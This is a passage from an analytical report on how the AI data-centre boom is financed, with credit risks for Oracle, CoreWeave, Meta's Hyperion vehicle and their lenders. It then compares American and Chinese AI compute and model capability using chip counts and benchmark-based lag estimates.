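Oracle, by contrast, was already spending everything it earned from operations before the largest projects began. In February 2026, it announced that it would raise $45–50 billion during the year, more than twice its operating cash flow for 2025. It planned to raise about half from bonds and the rest from shares and securities that convert into shares. Much of its construction is for OpenAI, which reportedly agreed in 2025 to buy some $300 billion of computing from Oracle over about five years. Oracle's ability to repay its lenders therefore depends partly on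 OpenAI's ability to pay for that computing.

Specialised cloud companies, which rent out AI chips and have no older business to help fund their spending, depend even more on credit. CoreWeave, the best known of them, told investors in February 2026 to expect revenue of $12–13 billion for the year and capital expenditure of $30–35 billion. Even if it had no running costs, it would have to raise more than half of that capital expenditure from outside.

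OpenAI and Anthropic own little that a lender could seize, so they have relied heavily on selling shares, often to their own suppliers. Their obligations are mostly promises to buy computing power. A cloud company that has borrowed to fulfil such a contract needs the payments as much as a lender would, even though the contract doesn't look like debt.

### How a special-purpose vehicle works

Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana shows how a rich company can pay for a data centre with money that it doesn't record as its own debt. Meta announced the deal in October 2025 with Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm. It works like this:

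1. Meta and funds managed by Blue Owl set up a joint venture to own the campus. Blue Owl's funds hold 80 percent and Meta holds 20 percent. They put the cost of the buildings and the long-lived power, cooling and network equipment at about $27 billion.
2. A separate company on Blue Owl's side sells bonds to investors to raise most of the money.
3. Meta transfers the land and the unfinished construction to the joint venture and receives about $3 billion in cash.
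4. The joint venture builds the campus, with Meta managing the work.
5. Meta rents the finished campus. Its rent passes through the joint venture and pays the bondholders. The first lease lasts four years, and Meta can extend it.
6. If Meta leaves during the first 16 years of operation and the campus has lost too much value, Meta pays compensation up to a fixed limit.

If Meta left when the guaranteed value was $20 billion and the campus was worth $12 billion, it would owe the $8 billion difference, or less if the limit on its payment were lower. The bondholders can claim only the rent and this guarantee from Meta, which is why the bonds don't count as Meta's debt.

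This arrangement costs Meta more than issuing its own bonds. According to press reports at the time, the bonds paid 6.58 percent, about 2.25 percentage points more than US government bonds. Meta's own long-term bonds, sold the same month, paid a little over one point more than government bonds. On $27 billion, the extra interest comes to roughly $300 million a year. In return, Meta reports less debt and can leave the arrangement after a few years with a limited loss. The bondholders get higher interest for taking on the part of the risk that Meta has not guaranteed.

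Much of the industry uses a version of this arrangement with weaker companies as intermediaries. A developer with little money of its own signs a long lease with a large technology company, then borrows from lenders who are in effect relying on the tenant's promise to pay rent. According to EconoTimes' account of the Fed report, large technology companies may in this way absorb losses from weaker firms, so their economic exposure is larger than their balance sheets suggest.

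### When suppliers guarantee and fund their customers

Chipmakers also often guarantee the future value of their chips so that cloud companies and model developers can borrow against them, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a summary of the Fed report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

Suppose a small cloud company borrows $1 billion to buy chips, and the chipmaker guarantees that they will be worth at least $400 million in three years. If the cloud company defaults at that point and the chips sell for only $150 million, the chipmaker pays the lender the $250 million difference. The guarantee makes the loan safer for the lender, so the cloud company can buy more chips.

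Used chips lose value fastest when demand for AI slumps or a much better chip comes out. In a slump, the chipmaker would have to pay out on its guarantees for old chips while selling fewer new ones, and the chips that lenders had seized would compete with its new stock. Its guarantee therefore protects a lender much better against one customer's failure than against a general downturn.

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, which uses the money to buy from the supplier. In November 2025, for example, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing that runs on Nvidia's chips from Microsoft. The same money can therefore appear as an investment in one set of accounts and as revenue in another.

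In EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026), Barr puts the large cloud and chip companies' total stakes in model developers and cloud start-ups at more than $100 billion. That is small relative to the suppliers' balance sheets and only about 15 percent of what four hyperscalers planned to invest in 2026, so circular deals can't account for most of the investment. But the recipients depend on this money, and Barr warned that they will eventually need to replace it with revenue from paying customers. In the Anthropic deal, the investors promised at most half of what Anthropic promised to spend.

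The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) finds that circular financing, in which suppliers fund their own customers, makes the underlying demand for AI computing hard to gauge. A supplier's order book looks equally full whether its customers are spending their own income or the supplier's money. Investing in a customer can still be sensible, because it gives a promising company access to equipment it couldn't otherwise afford, and the supplier shares in the gain if the company succeeds. But the supplier loses both its investment and a customer if the company fails.

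### Who would bear the losses

Losses would fall first on shareholders and then on whoever holds the riskiest debt. The Fed found that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and business development companies hold many of the riskier claims on data-centre projects. Business development companies are American funds that lend investors' money to firms that may struggle to borrow elsewhere. Ordinary savers and policyholders could therefore lose money without having chosen to invest in AI.

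Some of these lenders are already under pressure. 樊's summary reports that the share prices of business development companies have fallen, that some funds are still limiting withdrawals, and that more money is leaving than coming in. A fund in that position can't easily make new loans, even if its existing data-centre loans are doing well.

The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to borrowers that include large technology companies, developers, special-purpose vehicles, private-credit funds and the utilities that supply them with power. A bank may therefore have lent to a fund that lent to a developer whose tenant also owes the bank money. Most of the $1 trillion is unlikely to be at risk at once, since a loan to Microsoft is much safer than a loan to a developer with one tenant. But the links between these borrowers make them more likely to get into financial trouble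 at the same time.

Barr worries less about direct losses than about how investors would react, because the debt behind the boom remains limited and large banks have plenty of capital. When nobody knows who would bear the losses, investors may sell everything connected with AI instead of working out which companies are in danger. Hedge funds could deepen the fall in prices. They often trade with borrowed money, so falling prices can force them to sell, which pushes prices down further.

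Markets had a partial test of this in November. Companies in the Nasdaq index, led by Nvidia, lost more than $4 trillion in value in one week before prices partly recovered. According to Morningstar, some hedge funds amplified the moves by cutting their borrowing, but the Bank of England found no significant impact on wider markets. It is mildly reassuring that share prices could fall this far without a credit crisis. But no large AI borrower defaulted that week, so lenders did not have to work out which firms owed money to which others.

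### Two ways to read the debt

Brill, the Invesco bond manager, is optimistic. He argues that the hyperscalers' earnings have grown nearly as fast as their debt, so the ratio of debt to earnings, which credit analysts use to judge whether a company can repay, has hardly worsened. Brill has an interest in sounding calm, but his argument is good, if limited. A company that doubles both its debt and its earnings is no more likely to default because of the debt alone.

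Earnings can be misleading during a building boom, however. When a company buys $60 billion of servers and expects them to last six years, it spends the $60 billion at once but subtracts only $10 billion a year from its profits. Analysts often use a measure of earnings that leaves out even the $10 billion. Earnings can therefore keep rising while free cash flow turns negative. The ratio also leaves out leases that haven't begun, which will require regular payments within a few years.

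Lenders seem to accept Brill's view of the strongest companies but to be more doubtful about the rest. 樊's summary of the Fed report, whose data end in October, shows credit spreads below their long-term median. Since the spring, spreads had changed little on investment-grade bonds and risen slightly on high-yield bonds, which riskier companies issue. The Bank of England reported a month later that spreads had widened for lower-rated borrowers linked to AI. Oracle's spreads have also widened.

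Professional investors are more nervous than these prices suggest. In a survey for the Fed report, 20 of 23 market contacts (87 percent) named AI as a leading risk to the financial system, up from 10 of 20 (50 percent) in the spring. The samples are so small that the exact percentages mean little, and several contacts were thinking of share prices or AI-driven cyberattacks rather than debt.

Borrowing can be expensive even when spreads are low. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) notes that government bond yields are near two-decade highs in several advanced economies, and that AI investment may be pushing interest rates up. The effect of higher rates varies greatly between companies. One extra percentage point on $800 billion of debt would cost $8 billion a year, less than 2 percent of what the five cloud companies took in from operations in 2025. A specialised cloud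 company that had to borrow $20 billion would pay $200 million more a year, possibly before a new data centre had earned anything.

### What would stop first if credit tightened

Developers without a signed tenant would probably stop first, because they have no contracted rent to borrow against and investors already prefer completed sites. Specialised cloud companies would come next. They borrow from the high-yield and private-credit funds that have the least money to spare, and they need new loans every year to meet their growth targets. Oracle could keep going for longer by selling shares or asking customers to pay for their own chips, but selling shares would dilute existing shareholders, and the customers would need enough money to buy the chips.

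A half-finished data centre adds no computing power. Companies put up the building and install power equipment before the computing hardware, which accounts for most of the cost. A developer whose credit ran out midway could have spent billions and still need most of the project's budget. A financially stronger company might then buy the site cheaply and finish it, so some of the planned capacity would still come online, but later.

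A credit squeeze would affect OpenAI and Anthropic through their investors and suppliers. They would have good reason to cut research and keep serving paying customers. This could harm the American lead more than losing a few data centres, because they would be cutting experiments needed for their next models. Google and Meta could keep training frontier models with their own money, so the squeeze might change which American company leads before it changed which country leads.

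If borrowing stopped, the hyperscalers would be the last to cut investment, and they wouldn't have to cut much. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta could invest over 50 percent more than they did in 2025 using only that year's operating cash flow, provided they stopped dividends and buybacks. Shareholders might object to that well before lenders objected to the borrowing.

Their income also depends partly on the weaker companies. Microsoft disclosed in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45 percent of its $625 billion backlog of cloud and software contracts. If OpenAI couldn't raise money, Microsoft would lose a large part of its expected growth and might decide that it had built enough. A shortage of credit among the weaker companies could therefore reduce investment by stronger ones, such as Microsoft, that could still borrow as much as they liked.

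A squeeze would probably reduce the American lead only modestly at first. Suppose it left the American stock of AI computing power a quarter smaller than it would otherwise have been. By the formula given earlier, with effective compute growing twelvefold a year on both sides, China's lag would shrink by about 1.4 months. It would shrink further if the squeeze also slowed American research or lasted long enough for American growth to fall well below China's.

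The commitments that worry central banks would also make companies slower to cut back on AI. A company that has signed a 15-year lease or a take-or-pay contract can't save much by leaving its data centres idle, so it has a strong reason to fill them and keep training models on them. In a downturn, these contracts would shift losses from lenders and developers to the largest companies' shareholders, while much of the computing power stayed in use.

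## Counting chips, power and money in the two countries

The effect of a credit squeeze on the American lead depends on how much more compute the United States has to begin with. Nobody has an exact figure, because companies rarely disclose how many chips they own, and an American company may own a data centre in Malaysia that a Chinese company uses. Estimates of the American advantage range from about 3:1 to more than 20:1, partly because researchers count different things.

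### A common unit for different chips

Researchers usually count chips in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022, and a chip that can do half as many calculations per second counts as half an H100. Epoch AI adds up sales of the main chips, using company accounts and analysts' estimates. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) uses these data to estimate worldwide sales from 2022 to 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents.

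H100-equivalents measure raw speed but not memory or software, which can matter as much. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the United States tightened its export rules in 2023, and the chip has little arithmetic power but fast memory. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s. These count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, even though an H20 may be better than an H100 at running finished models. Counting in H100-equivalents therefore understates how many users China can serve.

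Analysts can also estimate compute from electricity. Satellite images show a site's cooling equipment and substations, which suggest how much power it can use. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the world's 15 million H100 equivalents need more than 10 gigawatts, or roughly 0.7 kilowatts each. At that rate, a one-gigawatt site would hold about 1.5 million H100 equivalents. This estimate would be far too high for a site full of older or Chinese chips, which do less work per watt. Satellite images also can't show whether the halls are full or who is renting them.

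Lists of known sites have large gaps. *US vs China*, an anonymous website, gets an American advantage of seven or eight to one from an Epoch AI list that covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's cluster performance. The ratio is close to other estimates but adds little support to them.

### Where China's compute comes from

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, counted chips by the route through which Chinese companies got them.

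| Route | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | China's share of early sales |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | Only exposed cases leave evidence |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Real performance of the chips |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | Cloud companies don't disclose customers |
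| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

The smuggling estimate can change with a single court case. ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting about $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* has a higher estimate of 660,000 smuggled through 2025. It also reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. This gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't show which chips were shipped. Using Epoch AI's figure would raise ChinaTalk's total only to about 3 million.

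Rentals matter more. King estimates that Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure comes from press reports of deals, and the upper figure is everything cloud companies have available to rent. King thinks the true number is probably near the bottom of the range.

Even when a deal is known, it can be hard to tell who owns the customer. Nscale, a British cloud company, earned 73 percent of its 2025 revenue from Spring, a Singaporean company that turned out to be a subsidiary of ByteDance. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, traced the arrangement to a data centre in Norway. Nscale now has about $3 billion of leases with Chinese companies, including one to Tencent for 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in Indonesia, according to *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms*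 (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), a summary of a *Financial Times* report.

The Carnegie Endowment reported in May 2026 that Chinese customers had reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity on contracts of five to seven years, which were legal at the time. The United States has since begun to require licences for many such deals, and Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports that Nvidia's partners face a quota of 51 percent for customers from outside China. Washington can therefore reduce the largest item in ChinaTalk's table more easily than any other.

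### A check that proves less than it seems to

A companion analysis from ChinaTalk calculates how many chips China needs from how much AI the country uses. It estimates that Chinese chatbots, business software, recommendation systems and other services need 237,000 H100-equivalents running around the clock. Chips that serve users are busy only about 55 percent of the time, so China needs about 431,000. Training adds 128,000, for a total of about 560,000.

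The analysis then assumes that only 20 percent of the chips China has acquired are working at any moment, because the rest are in transit, being installed or waiting for their next job. Dividing 560,000 by 0.2 gives 2.8 million, the same as the count by route.

The two analysts worked separately, but their agreement is weak evidence. The workloads account for only 560,000 H100-equivalents, and multiplying that by five assumes that 20 percent of the chips are working. The total would be 5.6 million if 10 percent were working and 1.9 million if 30 percent were.

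### From national totals to individual developers

If China can use 2.8 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents and the United States can use all the rest, the American advantage is about six to one. ChinaTalk's range for China gives ratios between three to one and ten to one. These ratios slightly overstate the American advantage, because other countries use some of the rest.

The American advantage is much larger if we count only what each country owns. King puts China's projected ownership in 2026 at less than 5 percent of the American total. Epoch AI also counts chips by owner and leaves smuggled ones out of its Chinese figure. Ownership shows which country could cut off the other in a crisis, but access better indicates what developers can build today.

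The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that has argued against selling advanced chips to China, projects in *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (2026) that the United States will have access to about eight times as much compute as China at the end of 2026. It expects the five largest American developers to have, on average, about ten times as much as the five largest Chinese ones.

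ByteDance stands out among the five Chinese developers for how much compute it rents abroad. The biggest variable in ChinaTalk's estimate of rentals is a ByteDance cluster with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. An average across the five developers can understate ByteDance's compute. If ByteDance had half of their combined compute, the average American developer would have four times as much as ByteDance and 16 times as much as each of the others. With twelvefold annual growth, the lag formula would put ByteDance about seven months behind and the others about 13.

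OpenAI may have as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry, according to an estimate cited in Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*. Other estimates make this plausible, since Epoch AI puts OpenAI's share of the world's compute at 10 to 15 percent and ChinaTalk estimates China's at 14 percent. China could still rival OpenAI by giving most of its chips to a single project. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, imagined a Chinese national effort that controlled two-thirds of the country's compute while American compute remained scattered.

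### China's official figures

Some Chinese sources put China ahead. Qian and Liu (2025), in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness*, cite a white paper from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, that puts China's share of the world's "intelligent computing capacity" at 39 percent and the United States' at 31 percent. But the National Data Administration, a government agency, ranks China second in the world, with 1.59 million petaFLOPS at the end of 2025, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026).

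A petaFLOPS is a thousand trillion calculations per second. CGTN (2026) shows that the official count uses FP16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. An H100 can do roughly one petaFLOPS in this format, so China's official total equals about 1.6 million H100s. ChinaTalk's figures for chips inside China add up to 1.8 million, so the Chinese government and foreign observers roughly agree on how much computing power the country has.

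The estimates disagree about computing capacity outside China. The world's 20 million H100-equivalents come to about 20 million petaFLOPS. The white paper's 39 percent share for China would then be 7.8 million, five times China's official count. The white paper must use a much smaller world total, one that is either out of date or misses most American chips. The United States has no official total that could resolve the disagreement because private companies own most of the infrastructure and measure it in different ways, as The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) explains. It cites estimates that the United States has 50 to 75 percent of the world's capacity.

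The official definition also makes China's compute look more useful than it is. "Intelligent computing" covers servers with AI accelerators of any kind, so thousands of weak chips in scattered sites count for as much as one powerful cluster with the same peak speed. The Digital China Summit (2026) reported that China had 52 facilities with more than 10,000 accelerators each. A facility with 10,000 of Huawei's older Ascend 910B chips would be equivalent to only about 3,400 H100s.

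Official growth figures need similar care. *China plans to quadruple computing power for AI* reports that capacity nearly tripled in the year to June 2026, to 2.19 million petaFLOPS, and reached about 2.45 million in July. Different agencies supplied the June and July figures, which may explain part of the 12 percent rise in one month. The government's 2030 target of 9.8 million would require growth of only about 37 percent a year. If China merely met that target while American companies kept expanding at their recent pace, the gap would become much wider.

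### Who pays for China's data centres

The usual comparison of money makes the gap look even larger. Stanford University's AI Index counted $285.9 billion of private investment in American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion in Chinese AI, a ratio of 23 to one, according to Fortune (2026). These figures cover money that investors put into private companies, such as in a funding round for OpenAI, but leave out what Alibaba spends on its own data centres and most government support and bank loans.

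The ratio is smaller for capital expenditure. DC Journal cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that Chinese cloud companies would increase their capital expenditure by 65 percent in 2025 and invest $70 billion. The five American cloud companies spent about $377 billion in their 2025 financial years, a little over five times as much. The gap has probably widened since, given the American companies' plans for 2026.

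Alibaba's three-year plan averages about $18 billion a year. The *Financial Times* reported in December 2025 that ByteDance planned to spend about $23 billion in 2026. Tencent spent about $11 billion in 2024. It told investors in November 2025 that its 2025 spending would be higher than in 2024 but would miss its earlier target because it couldn't get enough chips. For the largest Chinese companies, then, a shortage of chips may limit investment more than a shortage of money does.

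Start-ups lack both, as Chan told Congress. Z.ai and MiniMax raised roughly $560 million and $620 million when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Together, they raised less than a quarter of what OpenAI spent on research and training compute in 2024.

Chinese technology companies also borrow, but less than American ones. In September 2025 Alibaba sold $3.2 billion of bonds that convert into shares, mostly to pay for cloud infrastructure, and Tencent sold bonds worth about $1.3 billion. Together they raised about a sixth of the cost of Meta's Hyperion campus. Alibaba may need to borrow more. Its free cash flow was negative by about $3 billion in the quarter to September 2025, though this was partly due to a price war in food delivery.

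The state's share is harder to measure. China's third national semiconductor fund, set up in 2024, has about $47 billion from the finance ministry, state banks and other public investors, but it supports chipmaking rather than data centres. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China pledged about $140 billion over five years to companies across the AI industry. That figure is a pledge and covers several kinds of finance, so it can't be added to the companies' capital expenditure. Local governments also back data centres, such as those in Wuhu, where DC Journal reports $37 billion of planned investment.

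China's large private companies therefore seem to pay for most of their expansion from profits, while debt plays a bigger part in state-backed projects. There seems to be no Chinese equivalent of the Federal Reserve's count, so a more precise answer isn't possible. China's debt is less likely to cause a sudden halt, because a state bank can extend a bad loan when officials want a project to continue.

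### Huawei's chips and the memory they need

China can't end its chip shortage by buying from domestic factories, because they make too few advanced chips. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, estimates that China has acquired about 600,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the newer 910C since early 2024. On paper, their combined computing power equals that of about 700,000 H100s, but it isn't clear how much of it they deliver in practice.

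Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, according to David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank. Feith, who supports export controls, thinks the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Huawei can make up for some of the gap by linking more chips together, but this takes more electricity and a very fast network. In 2025 Epoch AI found that more than 90 percent of 130 notable Chinese language models released through 2024 had been trained on Western hardware.

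Domestic output may not be growing quickly either. An American rule could allow China to buy up to a million chips, mostly Nvidia H200s. The Institute for Progress estimated that these would provide four times as much computing power as China could manufacture in 2026. An H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so this implies Chinese production of about 250,000 H100-equivalents for the year. That is less than Huawei's average for the previous two years on ChinaTalk's figures, though the two estimates may convert Chinese chips to H100-equivalents differently. Huawei also built many of its earlier chips from stockpiled foreign parts that it can't easily replace.

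The scarcest part is high-bandwidth memory. An AI processor constantly needs new data faster than ordinary memory can supply it, so manufacturers place stacks of special memory chips beside the processor. Three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States, make nearly all of it. The United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024. Chinese factories can therefore produce processors but lack the memory to go with them. China's main hope is the memory maker CXMT, and Huawei's output in 2027 and 2028 will depend heavily on how fast CXMT can expand.

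### Cheap electricity and its limits

China builds power stations much faster than the United States. Aberdeen Investments' *Who's winning the AI race?* reports that China has added 1,100 gigawatts of capacity since 2022, including 420 gigawatts in 2025. Chinese industry pays about half as much for electricity as large American companies do. The Next Web (2026) reports Stanford's finding that China's reserve margin, the capacity it has beyond peak demand, has never fallen below 80 percent. Stanford's researchers warn that the ageing American grid could hold back AI.

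So far, though, China has more power than its chips can use. If 15 million H100-equivalents need a little over 10 gigawatts, the capacity China added in 2025 was about 40 times what they need. Much of it was solar and wind, which on average produce well below their maximum, but even a fifth of the added capacity would be more than enough to run those chips.

Cheap electricity also saves relatively little. A gigawatt used continuously for a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $700 million, or 8 percent of the $8.5 billion that Epoch AI estimates a one-gigawatt data centre costs each year. Halving the price would save 4 percent. Chips that did a third less work for the same money would raise costs by far more. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* found that American data centres are much more cost-efficient than Chinese ones, but that unrestricted access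 to H200s would change the competition. Power could become a bigger advantage for China if its chip shortage eased.

### What extra compute can be spent on

The most obvious use of extra compute is to serve more customers, but casual users need little of it. ChinaTalk estimates that 300 million Chinese people who occasionally ask for a translation or use an AI photo filter need about 1,000 H100-equivalents between them. A single business that processes a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a year uses more compute than tens of millions of these people combined. A chip shortage would therefore not necessarily stop China from putting a chatbot on every phone, but it could stop Chinese companies from handing large amounts of office work to AI.

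Training a large model requires powerful chips with fast connections between them, so only part of a country's spare computing capacity can be used for it. Chinese developers also seem able to train large models on chips abroad. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance already use data centres in Southeast Asia to train their latest models. ChinaTalk doubts that training abroad is feasible because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but the chips in a training run mainly exchange data with each other, so their distance from China matters little.

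Frontier model developers don't control most of the American advantage in compute. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71 percent of the compute that Epoch AI tracks, and they use much of it for search, advertising and other customers' work. They could give more of it to their AI researchers, but Oracle, for example, needs its customers' rent to repay its lenders, so it can't lend chips for free to a research project, even one that might add to the national lead.

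## Measuring how far Chinese models trail American ones

American developers have better models as well as more compute, but the gap between the models is hard to measure. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and convert the scores into months of lag. For the best Chinese model of summer 2026, their estimates range from about six weeks to about a year, mostly because they choose different tests and count the months differently.

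### How test scores become months

Because a gain of two percentage points can be easy on one test and hard on another, researchers use item response theory, a statistical method from school and psychological testing. It gives each model an ability, and each test a difficulty and a slope. The difficulty is the ability a model needs to score 50 percent, and the slope is how sharply scores rise as ability rises. A computer then finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores at once. The formula is:

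expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

Suppose a test has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. A model with an ability of 150 should score 50 percent, and one with 155 should score 73 percent. Going from 165 to 170 is the same improvement in ability, but it raises the score only from 95 to 98 percent.

Epoch AI uses this method to combine many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. When the index began, a five-point gain roughly matched a doubling in the length of the tasks a model could complete. Since September 2024, the best models' scores have risen by about 14 points a year.

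Epoch AI measures the backward-looking gap on a given day by taking the best Chinese model's score and counting how long ago the best American model was last at or below that level. It treats scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to about the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest gap ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed the original GPT-4, then 14 months old.

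The time lag between Chinese and American models grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, then drops suddenly. The average lag is therefore longer than the lag on the day of a release, when most headlines about China catching up appear.

Epoch AI's scores from 1 September 2026 allow a more recent estimate. The table below shows when the American trend line passed the scores of some of the Chinese models that set a national record.

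| Chinese model | Release | Score | American trend passed this score | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | November 2024 | 2.2 months |
| Qwen3 Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | March 2025 | 4.1 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | April 2025 | 6.3 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | June 2025 | 7.3 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | August 2025 | 7.6 months |
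| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | November 2025 | 6.4 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | February 2026 | 5.1 months |

The lag grew for more than a year and then shrank quickly, but each figure is uncertain. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which corresponds to a lag of three to seven months. Other Chinese developers were further behind than Moonshot. By the same method, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max was about six and a half months behind when it came out in August. An updated DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, an improvement on DeepSeek's lag of more than nine months in April.

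Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones, which gives similar results because most leading Chinese models are open-weight. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports an average gap of four months, or 8 points, from January to May 2026, up from three months in October 2025. But at the frontier's average pace, 8 points is about seven months of progress. The number of months evidently depends a lot on the rule for matching models, so a difference of two or three months between studies may mean nothing.

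### What government testers found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests Chinese models on its own computers. In April 2026 it ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and gave each field equal weight. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was about eight months behind the frontier and performed much like GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results suggested that the model was level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, a lag of only two months.

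The choice of tests explains most of the difference, as some of CAISI's results show.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
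| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

DeepSeek's model did about as well as Opus 4.6 on the first two tests and much worse on the last three, which DeepSeek had left out of its own report. CAISI rates overall ability on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so on a task that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

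The pattern was similar half a year earlier. In tests by CAISI (2025), Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93 percent on one mathematics competition, compared with 92 percent for GPT-5, but only 40 percent on a set of hacking tasks, compared with 74 percent for GPT-5.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, measures the lag only in cybersecurity. It puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. For this estimate, the institute gave models 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The institute also used "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In that test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude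 Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

Chinese models lagged further behind American ones on the longer task, although UK AISI considers this weaker evidence because there were fewer simulated networks than short tasks. If the difference is real, it matters commercially, because American developers hope to charge most for models that can work for hours without help.

### Why a gap of 2.7 percent means so little

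In the Arena ranking, people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and the site converts the votes into chess-style ratings. The Next Web reported that in March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 led with 1,503, while ByteDance's best model had 1,464. Stanford University put the gap at 2.7 percent. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concluded that the distance between the two countries' top models "has closed almost completely", but noted growing doubts about the reliability of benchmarks.

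The percentage is almost meaningless because the rating scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut the gap to 1.6 percent without changing any votes. Converting the 39-point gap into votes is more useful. By the standard chess formula, people would prefer Claude's answer about 56 times in 100. This small lead suggests that many users would barely notice the difference, which should worry a lender, but it doesn't show how the models would compare on work that voters can't easily check.

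Other percentages for 2026 have the same weakness. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of the news company, put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May and 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. By October, the state-owned newspaper China Daily reported a gap of about 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Still, the figures suggest that the gap was narrowing.

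### Kimi K3, a model with several different lags

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and five weeks after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up. He argued in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* that K3 had overturned the usual view that Chinese models lag by six to eight months.

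Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, according to the newsletter writer scaling01. However, 24 of the 35 tested either vision or agentic work (multi-step tasks in which the model uses tools). None tested cybersecurity or very long documents, and they included little hard mathematics. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) concluded that K3 matched the American frontier in coding, but that the results couldn't show it was better overall.

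Tests by outsiders gave very different results depending on the subject.

| Test | Kimi K3 | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Code Arena: Frontend (votes on web pages) | 1,679 | Fable 5: 1,631 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | about 39% | close to 90% for the best |
| ExploitBench (attacks on browser software) | 32% | 76% on average for the leaders |
| The Last Ones (network attack, 32 steps) | 17 steps on average | 28.5 steps on average for the leaders |

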